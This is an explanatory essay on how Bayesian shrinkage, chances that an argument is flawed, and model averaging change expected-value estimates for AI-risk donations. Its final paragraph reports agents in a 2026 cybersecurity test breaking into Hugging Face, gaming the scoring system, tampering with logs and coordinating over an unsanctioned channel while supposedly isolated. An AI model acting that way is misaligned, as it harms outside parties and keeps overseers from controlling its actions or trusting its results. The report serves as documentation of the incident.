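Suppose the $10 million programme achieves nothing if the argument for it is flawed. Its expected value is then the original estimate multiplied by P(A), the probability that the argument is sound. With 10^16 future lives at stake, even a 99.99% chance of a flaw leaves the programme with 500 times the expected value of the health charity. A donor who accepts this reasoning should fund the programme even though they expect 9,999 out of every 10,000 such arguments to fail.

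### The exchange between Karnofsky and Ord

When Karnofsky objected to flat discounts in GiveWell's 2011 post, he had this kind of reasoning in mind. Ord commented the next day that he and Karnofsky agreed on most things, and mentioned his own paper on flawed arguments. Karnofsky replied that the paper used one of the methods he opposed, and quoted the passage that allows for a 90% chance that the paper itself is wrong.

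Ord answered that the paper was consistent with Bayesian probability but did not use a normal or log-normal prior, "for very good reasons" that he considered too far off topic to explain. A week later, Karnofsky wrote that most of his argument, including his complaint that Ord's method could make over-aggressive claims look "conservative", didn't depend on such priors.

Translating Karnofsky's formula into Ord's terms makes the disagreement clearer. When the error equals the claim, the formula leaves 1 ÷ (X² + 1) of a claim X. For a claim of 100, this is about one in 10,000, the same as a 99.99% chance of a flaw. For a claim of a million, it is one in a trillion. A fixed 99.99% discount is therefore harsher than Karnofsky's for claims below 100 and far milder for claims well above it.

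The table shows a claim's value under four rules for how confidence in the argument depends on its conclusion. Values are in standard deviations of Karnofsky's prior, and the last column closely matches his formula.

| Claimed value X | Confidence fixed at 0.01% | Confidence 1/√X | Confidence 1/X | Confidence 1/X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
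| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 1 million | 1 | 10^−12 |

Confidence in a claim has to fall at least as fast as the claimed value rises, or a large enough claim will always have the highest expected value.

### Why confidence might fall

Bayes's rule gives a reason for confidence in an argument to depend on its conclusion. Suppose that 90% of arguments about charities are sound and give the true value. True values follow a power law, in which one action in a million is worth at least a million times the minimum. The other 10% are flawed and give random figures, which are equally likely to fall within each factor of ten up to 10^20.

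Suppose someone argues that an action is worth between 1 million and 10 million times the minimum. Of every 10 million arguments, about 8 are sound and give a figure in that range, while 50,000 are flawed and give a figure in that range. The odds are therefore about 6,000 to 1 that this argument is flawed, even though 90% of all arguments are sound. For a claim a million times larger, the odds are 6 billion to 1, and the expected value stays the same.

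Confidence in an estimate would fall faster than the claimed value rises if large true values were rarer than assumed here, and more slowly if flawed arguments seldom produced large figures.

The source of the large number also matters. If astronomers doubled their estimate of the Earth's habitable lifetime, the figure of 10^16 future lives would double too, but a donor would have no reason to halve their confidence that a safety grant works. Karnofsky's rule would still cut the fraction of the estimate that remains after discounting to a quarter of its previous value, because the rule depends only on the size of the total. His suspicion is more appropriate for the claimed reduction in risk, which is easy to invent or exaggerate.

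Karnofsky's objection also fits the collider studies less well. Everyone alive was at stake whatever the safety argument concluded, and the argument supplied only a probability, so a fixed chance of a flaw in it could not make the danger grow without limit. The objection is much stronger when the same argument also supplies the enormous payoff.

### Raising a risk and lowering an effect

Ord and colleagues point out that their correction can raise or lower an estimate. Suppose someone would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% without a particular argument, and thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the argument implies a risk of one in a million, the combined figure is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times higher. If it implies a risk of 99%, the combined figure is just under 90%.

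The one-in-a-million effect of the $10 million programme is also tiny, but doubt does not raise it. The effect is the difference between the risk without the programme and the risk with it. Suppose a model estimates the risk at 1% without the programme and 0.9999% with it, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is 5% either way.

| | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
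|---|---|---|---|
| Model taken literally | 1% | 0.9999% | 1 in a million |
| After allowing for a flaw | 1.4% | 1.39991% | 0.9 in a million |

Allowing for doubt raises the estimated probability of the catastrophe by 40% and lowers the estimated effectiveness of the programme by 10%. Arguing that AI risk deserves attention because nobody can rule it out therefore doesn't show that a particular grant reduces that risk.

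A flawed argument may also mean that the programme does harm. If there is a 10% chance of gaining X and a 90% chance of losing a fifth as much, the expected value is

0.1X − 0.9 × 0.2X = −0.08X

The less likely the argument is to be sound, the less harm it takes to make the programme's expected value negative. With a 10% chance that the argument is sound, the programme is harmful in expectation if the average loss when the argument is flawed exceeds 11% of the claimed benefit. With a 0.01% chance, a loss of about 0.01% of the claimed benefit is enough. A donor who is 99.99% sure that the argument for the $10 million programme is flawed should worry that, if it is, the programme might raise the risk by as little as one in 10 billion. This threshold is the same whether 500 million or 10^16 future lives are at stake, because the number of lives multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

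A flawed programme can still do some good. A donor who values it at zero is assuming that its effects average to zero, and when the claimed benefit is astronomical, that assumption can matter more than the discount.

### Averaging over models

A donor may have several models of the future instead of one argument that is either sound or worthless. Suppose they are 90% confident in a model with 10^10 future lives and 10% confident in one with 10^16. The expected number is

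0.9 × 10^10 + 0.1 × 10^16 ≈ 10^15

The model the donor considers much more likely contributes only 0.0009% of the total expected value. The programme would be five times as good as the health charity under that model alone, but it is 500,000 times as good when the two models are averaged by the donor's confidence in each. Raising confidence in the smaller future from 90% to 99% cuts the total only tenfold. The two models contribute equally only when the donor is about 99.9999% confident in the smaller future.

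Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, objected to a way of reasoning that often leads to such totals. Someone hears that a donation will save the equivalent of 10^50 lives and, to avoid seeming overconfident, gives the claim at least a one-in-a-million chance. The donation then saves at least 10^44 lives in expectation, so a person who began by admitting confusion ends up certain that it is overwhelmingly valuable. It is also impossible to give every confusing claim a one-in-a-million chance. If ten million incompatible claims each received that probability, the total would be ten, and it can't exceed one.

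He proposed combining models according to how reliable they are. Each model gives an estimate of an action's expected value and a range for how far that estimate might move if the model's author improved it. If these ranges are independent normal curves, multiplying them weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, as in his 2011 formula.

Suppose one model estimates a value of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and another estimates a million, with a standard deviation of a million. The simple average of the two is about 500,000. Karnofsky's method produces 1.000001, because it gives the less precise second estimate almost no weight.

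Multiplying the curves makes sense when the models are independent, noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as two guesses at how much a grant reduces risk. Averaging them makes sense when the models are rival theories and only one can be right, such as one in which humanity soon dies out and another in which it lasts a billion years. A precise forecast from the theory of early extinction doesn't make that theory more likely to be true.

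Karnofsky argued that his approach didn't depend on a normal prior. In his example, a rough analysis gives a distribution spread almost evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from near zero to 10^49 lives. Ordinary experience of charity gives a much narrower range, though with a very fat tail. Combining the two leaves a range close to ordinary experience. But he later noted that he had used medians in his calculations because very fat tails produced unrealistically high means. He expected the same qualitative results for means but had not constructed a realistic example. This matters because expected value is a mean, and a few extreme possibilities can dominate the mean even when the median is ordinary.

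He wanted to be confident in the probability of success, but it did not have to be high. He thought that knowing the people and the issues well could justify supporting a charity with a very small estimated chance of success. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, even for an astronomical N, but would refuse to pay a mugger who made the same offer.

In his 2015 criticism, Matthews doubted that anyone could have such confidence about AI. He wrote that nobody understood the risks well enough to distinguish a tiny reduction in them from one dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, agreed that Pascal's mugging was philosophically shaky but said that the AI risk movement neither depended on it nor used it often. In an earlier discussion of GiveWell's post, Yudkowsky had similarly told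 colleagues to stop arguing from a small probability of a large impact. He thought that AI had a large probability of an extremely large impact.

### A future cut short by continuing risk

A small chance of a vast future dominates the average only if preventing one catastrophe gives humanity a real chance of reaching that future. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines what happens if it faces similar risks in every later century. Suppose each century has the same value, v, and the same chance, r, of ending in extinction. Counting a century only if humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

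v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore

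fr × v/r = fv

Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century. The gain doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save.

If each century contains 10^10 lives and the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10^10 lives. The $10 million programme then saves 50,000 lives in expectation, at $200 each. Continuing risk therefore reduces its advantage over the health charity from 5-million-fold to 25-fold.

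Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figure. If each century's value is proportional to the square of its number, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value stays constant but an action removes a tenth of the risk in every century, the gain is only five-ninths of the present century's value.

The best prospect is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk, again measured in present centuries, assuming risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

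| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

An astronomical gain therefore requires the danger to end soon and later risk to be extremely low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. People who think present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Greater international unity might help. But several countries already contain at least 5% of humanity, so by Thorstad's reasoning, uniting the world could make safety at most 20 times as important to the people deciding how much to spend on it.

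Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that risk would fall. As people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that governments may spend too little on safety even when more would be best. *High risk, low reward* leaves aside the possibility of advanced AI ending the dangerous period by helping a single authority to control other risks. That omission matters here because some people expect AI to be both the greatest danger and the way to secure a long future.

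### One credible model

The philosopher Richard Chappell argued in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that such doubts are not enough to establish low stakes. Even if a person is 99% confident in models in which the future is short, a 1% chance of an extremely long future can make the expected stakes high. Chappell applied this argument to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. That version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), concluded that the hypothesis of falling risk was probably false, and that pessimism about risk might therefore weaken the case for reducing it.

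Chappell is right that showing a model is probably false doesn't settle the expected value. If we give a 1% chance to a model in which surviving this century secures 10^16 lives, and the remaining 99% to constant 20% risk, the programme is about 50,000 times as good as the health charity, instead of 25 times. Chappell suspects that some disagreements about longtermist projects arise because people compare their best guesses instead of averages over every model they take seriously.

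In December 2025, Thorstad called this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objected that proponents cannot simply assume the 1%. The hypothesis combines four claims: risk is high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay low for perhaps a million years or more. If each claim has a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8%. If each has a 1% chance, it is one in 100 million.

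Thorstad also pointed out that it is easy to invent hypotheses with vast stakes. One example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs forever. Nobody should give this a 1% chance just because it would be terrible. Most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, since they are incompatible with one another.

Allowing for doubt repeatedly can also greatly reduce an estimate. Suppose the programme depends on several doubtful claims, each with a 1% chance of being true given the others. Three such claims reduce its 5-million-fold advantage to a factor of five, and a fourth makes it worse than the health charity. With Bostrom's 10^52 future lives, the programme would still be better than the charity after 21 such claims. This is why Thorstad prefers to accumulate objections that each reduce the estimate by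 a few orders of magnitude, rather than seek one decisive refutation.

Chappell replied that the post was about how expected value works and did not argue for any particular probability. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* lets people assign a claim a vanishingly small probability if they think it deserves one, as Chappell does with Pascal's mugger. It also makes an exception where equally plausible high stakes point in the opposite direction. The remaining dispute is over the probability of a lasting fall in risk. There is more reason to expect one than a time of carols, because people generally want to survive and can work toward lower risk, while nobody is trying to bring about the carols.

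A civilisation's expected lifespan can have no upper limit even if its extinction risk falls slowly. Suppose the risk in century N is about 1/N, a reasonable estimate for a civilisation that has already survived that long. The chance of surviving N centuries then falls only in proportion to 1/N, and adding these chances gives an unlimited expected lifespan. A commenter on Chappell's post at first objected that an enormous future would require absurdly small later risks, but later withdrew the objection. In the commenter's example, a risk of one in 1,000 in the 50th century halves every century and reaches about 10^−18 by the 100th.

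But the total grows very slowly. Suppose the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on. Humanity can expect to survive only about 49 of the next million centuries. This is much more than the four it can expect with a constant 20% risk, but far too few to make the value astronomical. A gradual decline in risk would make it astronomical only if the future can last vastly longer, or if later centuries are worth far more than this one.

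Another participant in the dispute distinguished the chance of a vast future from anyone's ability to change that chance. If an action eliminates the risk of extinction for ten years but postpones extinction by only one second, it adds about 317 years of human life across a population of 10 billion. A donor can therefore think a vast future is quite likely and still doubt that a grant makes it more likely. Chappell finds it credible that avoiding extinction this century would secure such a future, and anyone making this kind of calculation has to defend that assumption.

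### When uncertainty raises expected losses

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about a model could strengthen the case for preventing a catastrophe. People don't know the parameters of the distribution they use to describe the danger, and this uncertainty fattens the distribution's tails even after they have learned from the available data. Weitzman showed that the expected cost of extreme outcomes can therefore outweigh the effects of discounting, the usual practice of giving future costs less weight.

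For example, a researcher might use ten observations from a normal distribution to estimate its mean and standard deviation. If both estimates were exact, a new observation would have about a one in 3.5 million chance of being at least five standard deviations above the mean. But the true standard deviation might be larger than the estimate. With a standard uninformative prior, allowing for uncertainty in both estimates raises the chance to about one in 2,000. More observations reduce the difference, but with any finite number, the tail of the predictive distribution still follows a power law rather than a normal curve.

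If the harm grows fast enough with the size of the shock, these rare events make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". The theorem resembles the correction for collider studies because in both cases a precise model makes disaster look rarer than it should.

The economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. If the tail is thin enough, or the possible loss has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite. Counting extinction as a loss of 10^16 lives sets such a limit, although the expected loss may still be enormous. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails and catastrophe than to the theorem itself.

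Fatter tails make preventing a catastrophe more valuable, but they may also make a particular programme's effect less certain if the worst outcomes come from causes its designers failed to foresee.

### Planning for one's own overestimates

In Russell's dialogue, Arnauld also explains to Pascal why people may overestimate tiny probabilities even when their errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If the true probability is 10^−15 and someone guesses 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 equally often, the average guess is 3.7 times the true probability. Arnauld therefore advises Pascal to decide on a discount before meeting another mugger.

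Arnauld extends the advice to donors choosing between nets that prevent fevers and "magical machines" that might help far more people. These donors may overestimate the machines' chance of success even though nobody is trying to trick them.

The example assumes that the true probabilities of muggers being honest centre on 10^−16 with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and that Pascal's errors have a spread of three. Arnauld concludes that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, but that doesn't follow from those spreads. The posterior median is about 600 times lower than the estimate. The posterior mean, which determines the expected value, is 2.6 times the estimate, because a small chance that the true probability is much larger dominates the average. Pascal should therefore raise this estimate slightly and discount only estimates above about 4 × 10^−12.

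If the true probabilities had a spread of only one order of magnitude and his errors stayed the same, Pascal should divide the estimate of 10^−12 by about 370. To know whether his estimate is too high or too low, he needs a view of both how much honesty varies among muggers and his own mistakes. A donor needs the same kind of view about programmes that claim to reduce existential risk.

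## Both corrections applied to AI risk estimates

With 10^16 future lives at stake, the $10 million programme looks 5 million times as good as the health charity. The table shows its value after each correction, as a multiple of the health charity's. For the log-normal and power-law priors, spreads and errors are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the median programme is as good as the health charity.

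| Correction | Median | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 5 million |
| Normal prior (mean 0, spread 1), error equal to the estimate | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |
| Normal prior (mean 0, spread 1), error equal to the square root of the estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Log-normal prior, spread 1, error 2 | 22 | 180 |
| Log-normal prior, spread 1, error 1 | 2,200 | 8,400 |
| Log-normal prior, spread 0.5, error 2 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
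| Log-normal prior, spread 2, error 2 | 2,200 | 450,000 |
| Power-law prior, tail exponent 1.5, error 2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 99% chance that the argument is worthless | 0 | 50,000 |
| 99.99% chance that the argument is worthless | 0 | 500 |

The health charity comes out ahead in only one row, by 5 million to one. The shape of the prior explains most of the gap between that row and the log-normal ones. A programme ten times as good as the charity is almost impossible under the normal prior, but about one programme in six is at least that good under a log-normal prior with a spread of one order of magnitude.

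The programme's expected value also depends heavily on the spread of the prior. With the error held at two orders of magnitude, widening the prior from half an order of magnitude to two raises the expected value from 4.6 to 450,000. A spread of about 0.7, as among estimates for health programmes, would give 17.

Setting the prior's median equal to the health charity's value is generous, because GiveWell picked that charity as one of the best it could find. With a spread of one order of magnitude, this prior makes a programme the donor knows nothing about worth 14 times as much as the charity in expectation. If the median programme is only a hundredth as good as the charity, the estimate with an error of two orders of magnitude shrinks to 4.6 times the charity's value instead of 180 times. The charity has the higher expected value once the median falls below about 1/670 of the charity's value.

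A donor can use both corrections at once. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being sound, and even a sound argument leaves an error of two orders of magnitude. If the programme achieves nothing when the argument is flawed, its expected value is 1% of 180, or 1.8. If a flaw only makes the estimate uninformative, the donor returns to the prior mean of 14 in that case, and the expected value is about 16. The donor also has to keep the two kinds of error separate, because if the two orders of magnitude already allow for mistakes in the argument, the 99% chance of a flaw counts those mistakes twice.

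### The three inputs behind the figure

The chance of catastrophe, the share of that chance the programme removes, and the number of lives at stake are uncertain in different ways, so applying a single discount to their product is crude.

Shrinkage suits estimates of the share of the risk that an intervention removes, and averaging over rival theories suits estimates of the size of the future. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe need some of both corrections. Forecasters' guesses are noisy, which is a reason to pool and shrink them, but many forecasters rely on the same arguments, so a single flaw in those arguments could mislead them all.

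To see which errors matter most, suppose for now that the size of the future is known, and that the typical error is half an order of magnitude for the chance of catastrophe and one and a half for the share removed. If the two errors are independent, the total error is about 1.6 orders of magnitude. Under the log-normal prior with a spread of one, the programme is then worth about 550 times as much as the charity. If research halved the error in the chance of catastrophe without changing the estimate, this would rise to 670. If it instead halved the error in the share removed, again without changing the estimate, this would rise to about 16,000.

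Which option is better still depends on the size of the future. Suppose shrinkage cuts the share of risk removed by a factor of 100. If the donor gives a future of 10^16 lives a 1% chance and ignores the smaller futures, the programme's advantage over the health charity falls from a factor of 5 million to 500. If continuing risk limits the future to 5 × 10^10 lives, the advantage starts at a factor of 25, and the same shrinkage makes the health charity four times better.

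### Explicit shrinkage with a different error for each cause

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make the Bayesian adjustment formally in most cases. Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, tried to do it for global poverty, animal welfare and AI safety to decide where to donate. The model measured value in units of the direct benefit of a dollar given to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households.

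Dickens used a log-normal prior with a spread of half an order of magnitude and gave each cause its own error: about 0.1 orders of magnitude for cash transfers, 0.3 for malaria nets, 0.8 for campaigns against caging hens, and 2 for AI safety. With those errors, the estimate for cash transfers gets a weight of 96%, nets 74%, hen campaigns 28%, and AI safety 6%. The errors for cash and nets came from differences among GiveWell's past estimates and among its staff. The error for the hen campaigns came from ranges for each input.

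Before building the full model, Dickens tried several priors on rough estimates for each cause. The table shows two of them. GiveWell had rated malaria nets at 11 times the value of cash, and Dickens's raw estimate for existential risk work was 10^40 times.

| Prior, with its median at GiveDirectly | Malaria nets | Existential risk work |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11 | 10^40 |
| Log-normal, spread 0.5 | 5.8 | 225 |
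| Log-normal, spread 1 | 9.0 | 100 million |
| Log-normal, spread 1.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Power law, tail exponent 3 | 6.8 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Power law, tail exponent 1.5 | 8.5 | 6 × 10^30 |

Dickens called all these figures expected values, but the log-normal ones are medians. For existential risk work, the means are between 2 and 45 times higher, which is a small difference compared with those between rows.

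Dickens hoped to choose a prior by checking it against familiar comparisons and then rely on it for unfamiliar ones. One familiar comparison was that a dollar spent on nets seemed worth about $6 to $8 in cash transfers. This doesn't work for existential risk, because intuitions about nets aren't precise enough to choose between priors that give very different estimates for it. In the table, the second log-normal prior and the last power law give similar values for nets, 9.0 and 8.5, but their values for existential risk work differ by a factor of 6 × 10^22.

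Dickens chose a prior partly by looking at its results for existential risk. Under one power-law prior, a dollar spent on AI safety was worth more than $94 quadrillion in cash transfers. Dickens found this implausible and settled on the narrowest log-normal prior because its results seemed more reasonable, but admitted that this method begs the question a bit. Choosing a prior this way can make someone's views consistent, but it provides no independent evidence that the value of AI safety work is modest.

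In the full model, AI safety came out 10,000 times as good as the direct effects of cash transfers. This relied on a prior median of 100 for work that affects the far future. When Dickens gave every cause a median of 1, the figure fell to 119 times, or about 16 times the adjusted value of malaria nets. Reducing the prior median by a factor of 100 reduced the result by a factor of 84, so the estimate itself contributed little.

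Shrinkage also changed the ranking. The raw estimate for AI safety was about 100 times the one for animal advocacy, but after the adjustment the estimate for advocacy was twice as high because it was less uncertain to begin with. To make AI safety rank higher again, Dickens had to widen the prior's spread to three orders of magnitude or cut the error in one input, the amount of work needed to make AI safe, from 1.7 orders of magnitude to about 1.

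A third option, persuading AI researchers to care about animals, had seemed better still, supposedly worth 100,000 times as much as cash transfers. Less than three weeks after publishing the model, Dickens found a simple arithmetic mistake that had thrown the raw estimate off by several orders of magnitude. After the correction, the option looked slightly worse than AI safety research. Shrinkage had not kept it from the top of the list, because the stated uncertainty covered the inputs but not the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues had this kind of flaw in mind.

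Shulman also argued that some of Dickens's figures for the welfare of future minds were wrong by orders of magnitude even on Dickens's own premises, and that the prior discounted only some kinds of evidence. He thought it bizarre to give a 30% chance to galaxies full of factory farms, since such an advanced civilisation could make the same food far more cheaply without them. Dickens agreed with most of these points and changed several inputs.

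### Simulations and research years

The research organisation Rethink Priorities took a different approach in 2023 with a tool that compares health, animal welfare and existential risk projects. Users give a range for each input instead of a single number. The tool draws a value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times. Each draw also randomly determines whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires. Under the default settings, a large AI project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect.

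When users allowed for a long future, the average for existential risk work was positive in some runs and negative in others, even with 150,000 draws per run. It stabilised only after billions of draws. Simulating the $10 million programme would be similarly unreliable. The programme prevents a catastrophe in one draw in a million, so 86% of runs with 150,000 draws would include no successes.

A few extreme values determined the average, mainly those for how soon humanity's descendants die out and how fast they spread through space. The tool therefore stops counting after 1,000 years by default. If each century contains 10^10 lives, the same cut-off would make the $10 million programme 50 times as good as the health charity, instead of 5 million times. The cut-off therefore reduces the estimate more than a 99.99% chance of a flaw would.

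Rethink Priorities warned that the tool doesn't handle model uncertainty, so choosing the wrong inputs or leaving some out would make its ranges too narrow. The tool also treats its inputs as independent. If AI safety projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity expands fastest, the expected value could be massively negative. *Causes and uncertainty* summarises related work by Rethink Priorities that estimated how uncertainty grows with time and showed why a Bayesian might give less weight to longer-term estimates. This is a form of shrinkage in which the error depends on the estimate's time horizon.

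Other analysts avoid estimating the size of the future by measuring more immediate results of the work being evaluated. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review commissioned by SoGive, describes randomised trials as impossible in this field and recommends estimating intermediate outputs. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had models of this kind built for its programmes to attract and train researchers. The models count years of research, adjusted for the researcher's ability and seniority and the topic's relevance.

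Results ranged from 4.7 adjusted research years per million dollars, for a $9 million student programme called Atlas, to 29,000, for a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The event's lead of about 6,000-fold is a good candidate for the optimizer's curse. The seven real programmes have a spread of about 1.3 orders of magnitude. If each estimate has an error of one order of magnitude, subtracting the error variance leaves a true spread of 0.8 orders of magnitude. The estimates then get a weight of 39%, which shrinks the lead to about 30-fold. The event still comes first, but a donor would have much less reason to ignore the event's other advantages and drawbacks. Seven programmes are too few for a reliable prior, so this only shows how large the correction could be.

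Another input, how the value of research changes over time, was a matter of opinion. The models treat research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that early work can shape a young field. At that rate, a year of research now is worth six years of research eight years from now. Someone who thought research would become 20% more valuable each year, because later AI models will be more informative to study, would value that same year at only 0.23 years of the later research. For students who will finish their training in eight years, the two views give research values that differ by a factor of 26.

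Research years also leave out the last step, from research to a lower risk of catastrophe. The student's calculation in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) includes that step and values an extra early-career researcher at a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's charities, using inputs that the student considered very conservative. One reader raised the possibility that safety work has been harmful, which the student had not thought of. When the student asked whether to add a probability of harm to the model, the reader replied that understanding how earlier safety work might have done harm, and how to avoid repeating it, mattered more than adjusting the inputs.

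These estimates also go out of date quickly. In a 2025 discussion, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel pointed out that research topics can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and that an election can sharply reduce the value of an organisation that works with one party. One study GiveWell relies on took eight years. A similar study of an AI safety programme might be obsolete before anyone could use it, so better measurement alone may not reduce the error.

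### Counting only people now alive

Much of the dispute disappears if the benefits to living people are enough to justify AI risk work. In a conference talk, the researcher Anna Salamon estimated that a dollar spent on AI risk research saves eight living people in expectation, or about 12 cents per life. Kaas compared this with aid that saves a life for $1,000. On her estimate, the research was about 10,000 times better, so a donor who cared only about living people would prefer aid only if the estimate had less than a one in 10,000 chance of being right. At the health charity's current cost of $5,000 per life, the research would be 40,000 times better.

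Kaas's threshold depends heavily on Salamon's figure. The $10 million programme saves a living person for $1,250, 10,000 times Salamon's estimate. A much more cautious calculation by Gregory Lewis put the average cost of existential risk reduction at $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. For people with 40 years left to live, that is about $370,000 per life, 3 million times Salamon's figure and 74 times the health charity's cost per life. This is still good value by the standards of health spending in rich countries, and Lewis concluded that existential risk work matters even to people who don't count future generations.

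The two corrections can also move the estimate in opposite directions at this scale. A 99% chance that the argument is worthless cuts the expected value of the $10 million programme from 4 times that of the health charity to 0.04 times. The log-normal prior with a spread of one and an error of two raises it from 4 to 11, because an estimate of 4 is below the prior mean of 14. If the median programme is a hundredth as good as the charity, the same method gives 0.3. If only present lives count, a donor's view of the typical programme can therefore determine whether this one looks better than the charity.

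Spending to reduce AI risk is easier to justify for governments than for donors. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the far future. Jones's figure of $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death implies that a life is worth $10 million. If the US government counts only its own 335 million people, cutting the risk by one in a million saves 335 lives in expectation, which is worth $3.35 billion. That is 335 times the programme's $10 million cost, and it would still be more than three times the cost after a 99% discount.

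Spending 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, would pass if it cut the risk by at least one in 11,000. If this spending were as cost-effective as the $10 million programme, with no diminishing returns, it would cut the risk by three percentage points. Returns would surely diminish steeply at that scale, but the spending would still pass if it were 300 times less cost-effective than the programme.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) is a 2025 forum post about Jones's paper. One reader objected that health charities save lives for about one two-thousandth of the $10 million per life used in this calculation. The objection is serious for a donor who could give to either cause, but weaker for a government, whose alternative is usually another domestic programme, and for very large sums, which the best health charities could not absorb at the same price. Another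 reader thought the post's summary left out something more basic, how much risk reduction each dollar buys. Valuing lives at $10 million makes spending on AI risk easier to justify, but it isn't evidence that the spending reduces the risk.

### The chance of catastrophe

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. He wrote that each of the book's estimates could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* describes that margin as surprisingly narrow and suggests that even the order of magnitude could be uncertain. The possible error is lopsided, because an estimate of one in ten can be too low by at most a factor of ten but too high by any factor.

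titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the optimizer's curse to such estimates. An imaginary evaluator rates 100 threats to humanity. Their true probabilities start at one in 10 million and follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, and each estimate has an error of two orders of magnitude. In the median run, the threat that looked most dangerous was overrated by a factor of more than 50,000. A typical winner seemed to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity when its true chance was about one in a million.

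The overestimate depends on the inputs, and was about 1,000-fold with ten threats and a million-fold with 1,000 threats. When titotal tried a mixture of threats, half of them with an error of only one order of magnitude, the leading speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, so a large enough difference in uncertainty could reverse his ranking.

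One reader noted that the true risks in the simulation varied much less than the errors did, and thought this fully explained the result. titotal reran the simulation with more varied risks and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Another reader objected that the power law makes highly probable threats almost impossible from the start, and that the imaginary evaluator never learns from new evidence. Both objections concern the prior, which nobody can check against a record of past extinctions.

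The headline figure is a median, so it also overstates the discount a donor should apply to an expected value. Under titotal's main assumptions, a threat rated at 1% has a median true probability of about one in 3 million but a mean of about one in 85,000, because a few such threats are dangerous. The right discount is therefore about 850-fold. If the programme removes a fixed share of the risk, its advantage over the health charity falls from 5 million times to about 6,000 times when future lives count, while the charity is about 200 times better when only present lives count.

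Data on past harm don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives the example of a trend line fitted to deaths caused by AI so far. It would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. Their unreliability would be a good reason not to trust a precise number, but a government that ignores the number still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk.

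Recent events have reduced some of the doubts behind these probabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board.

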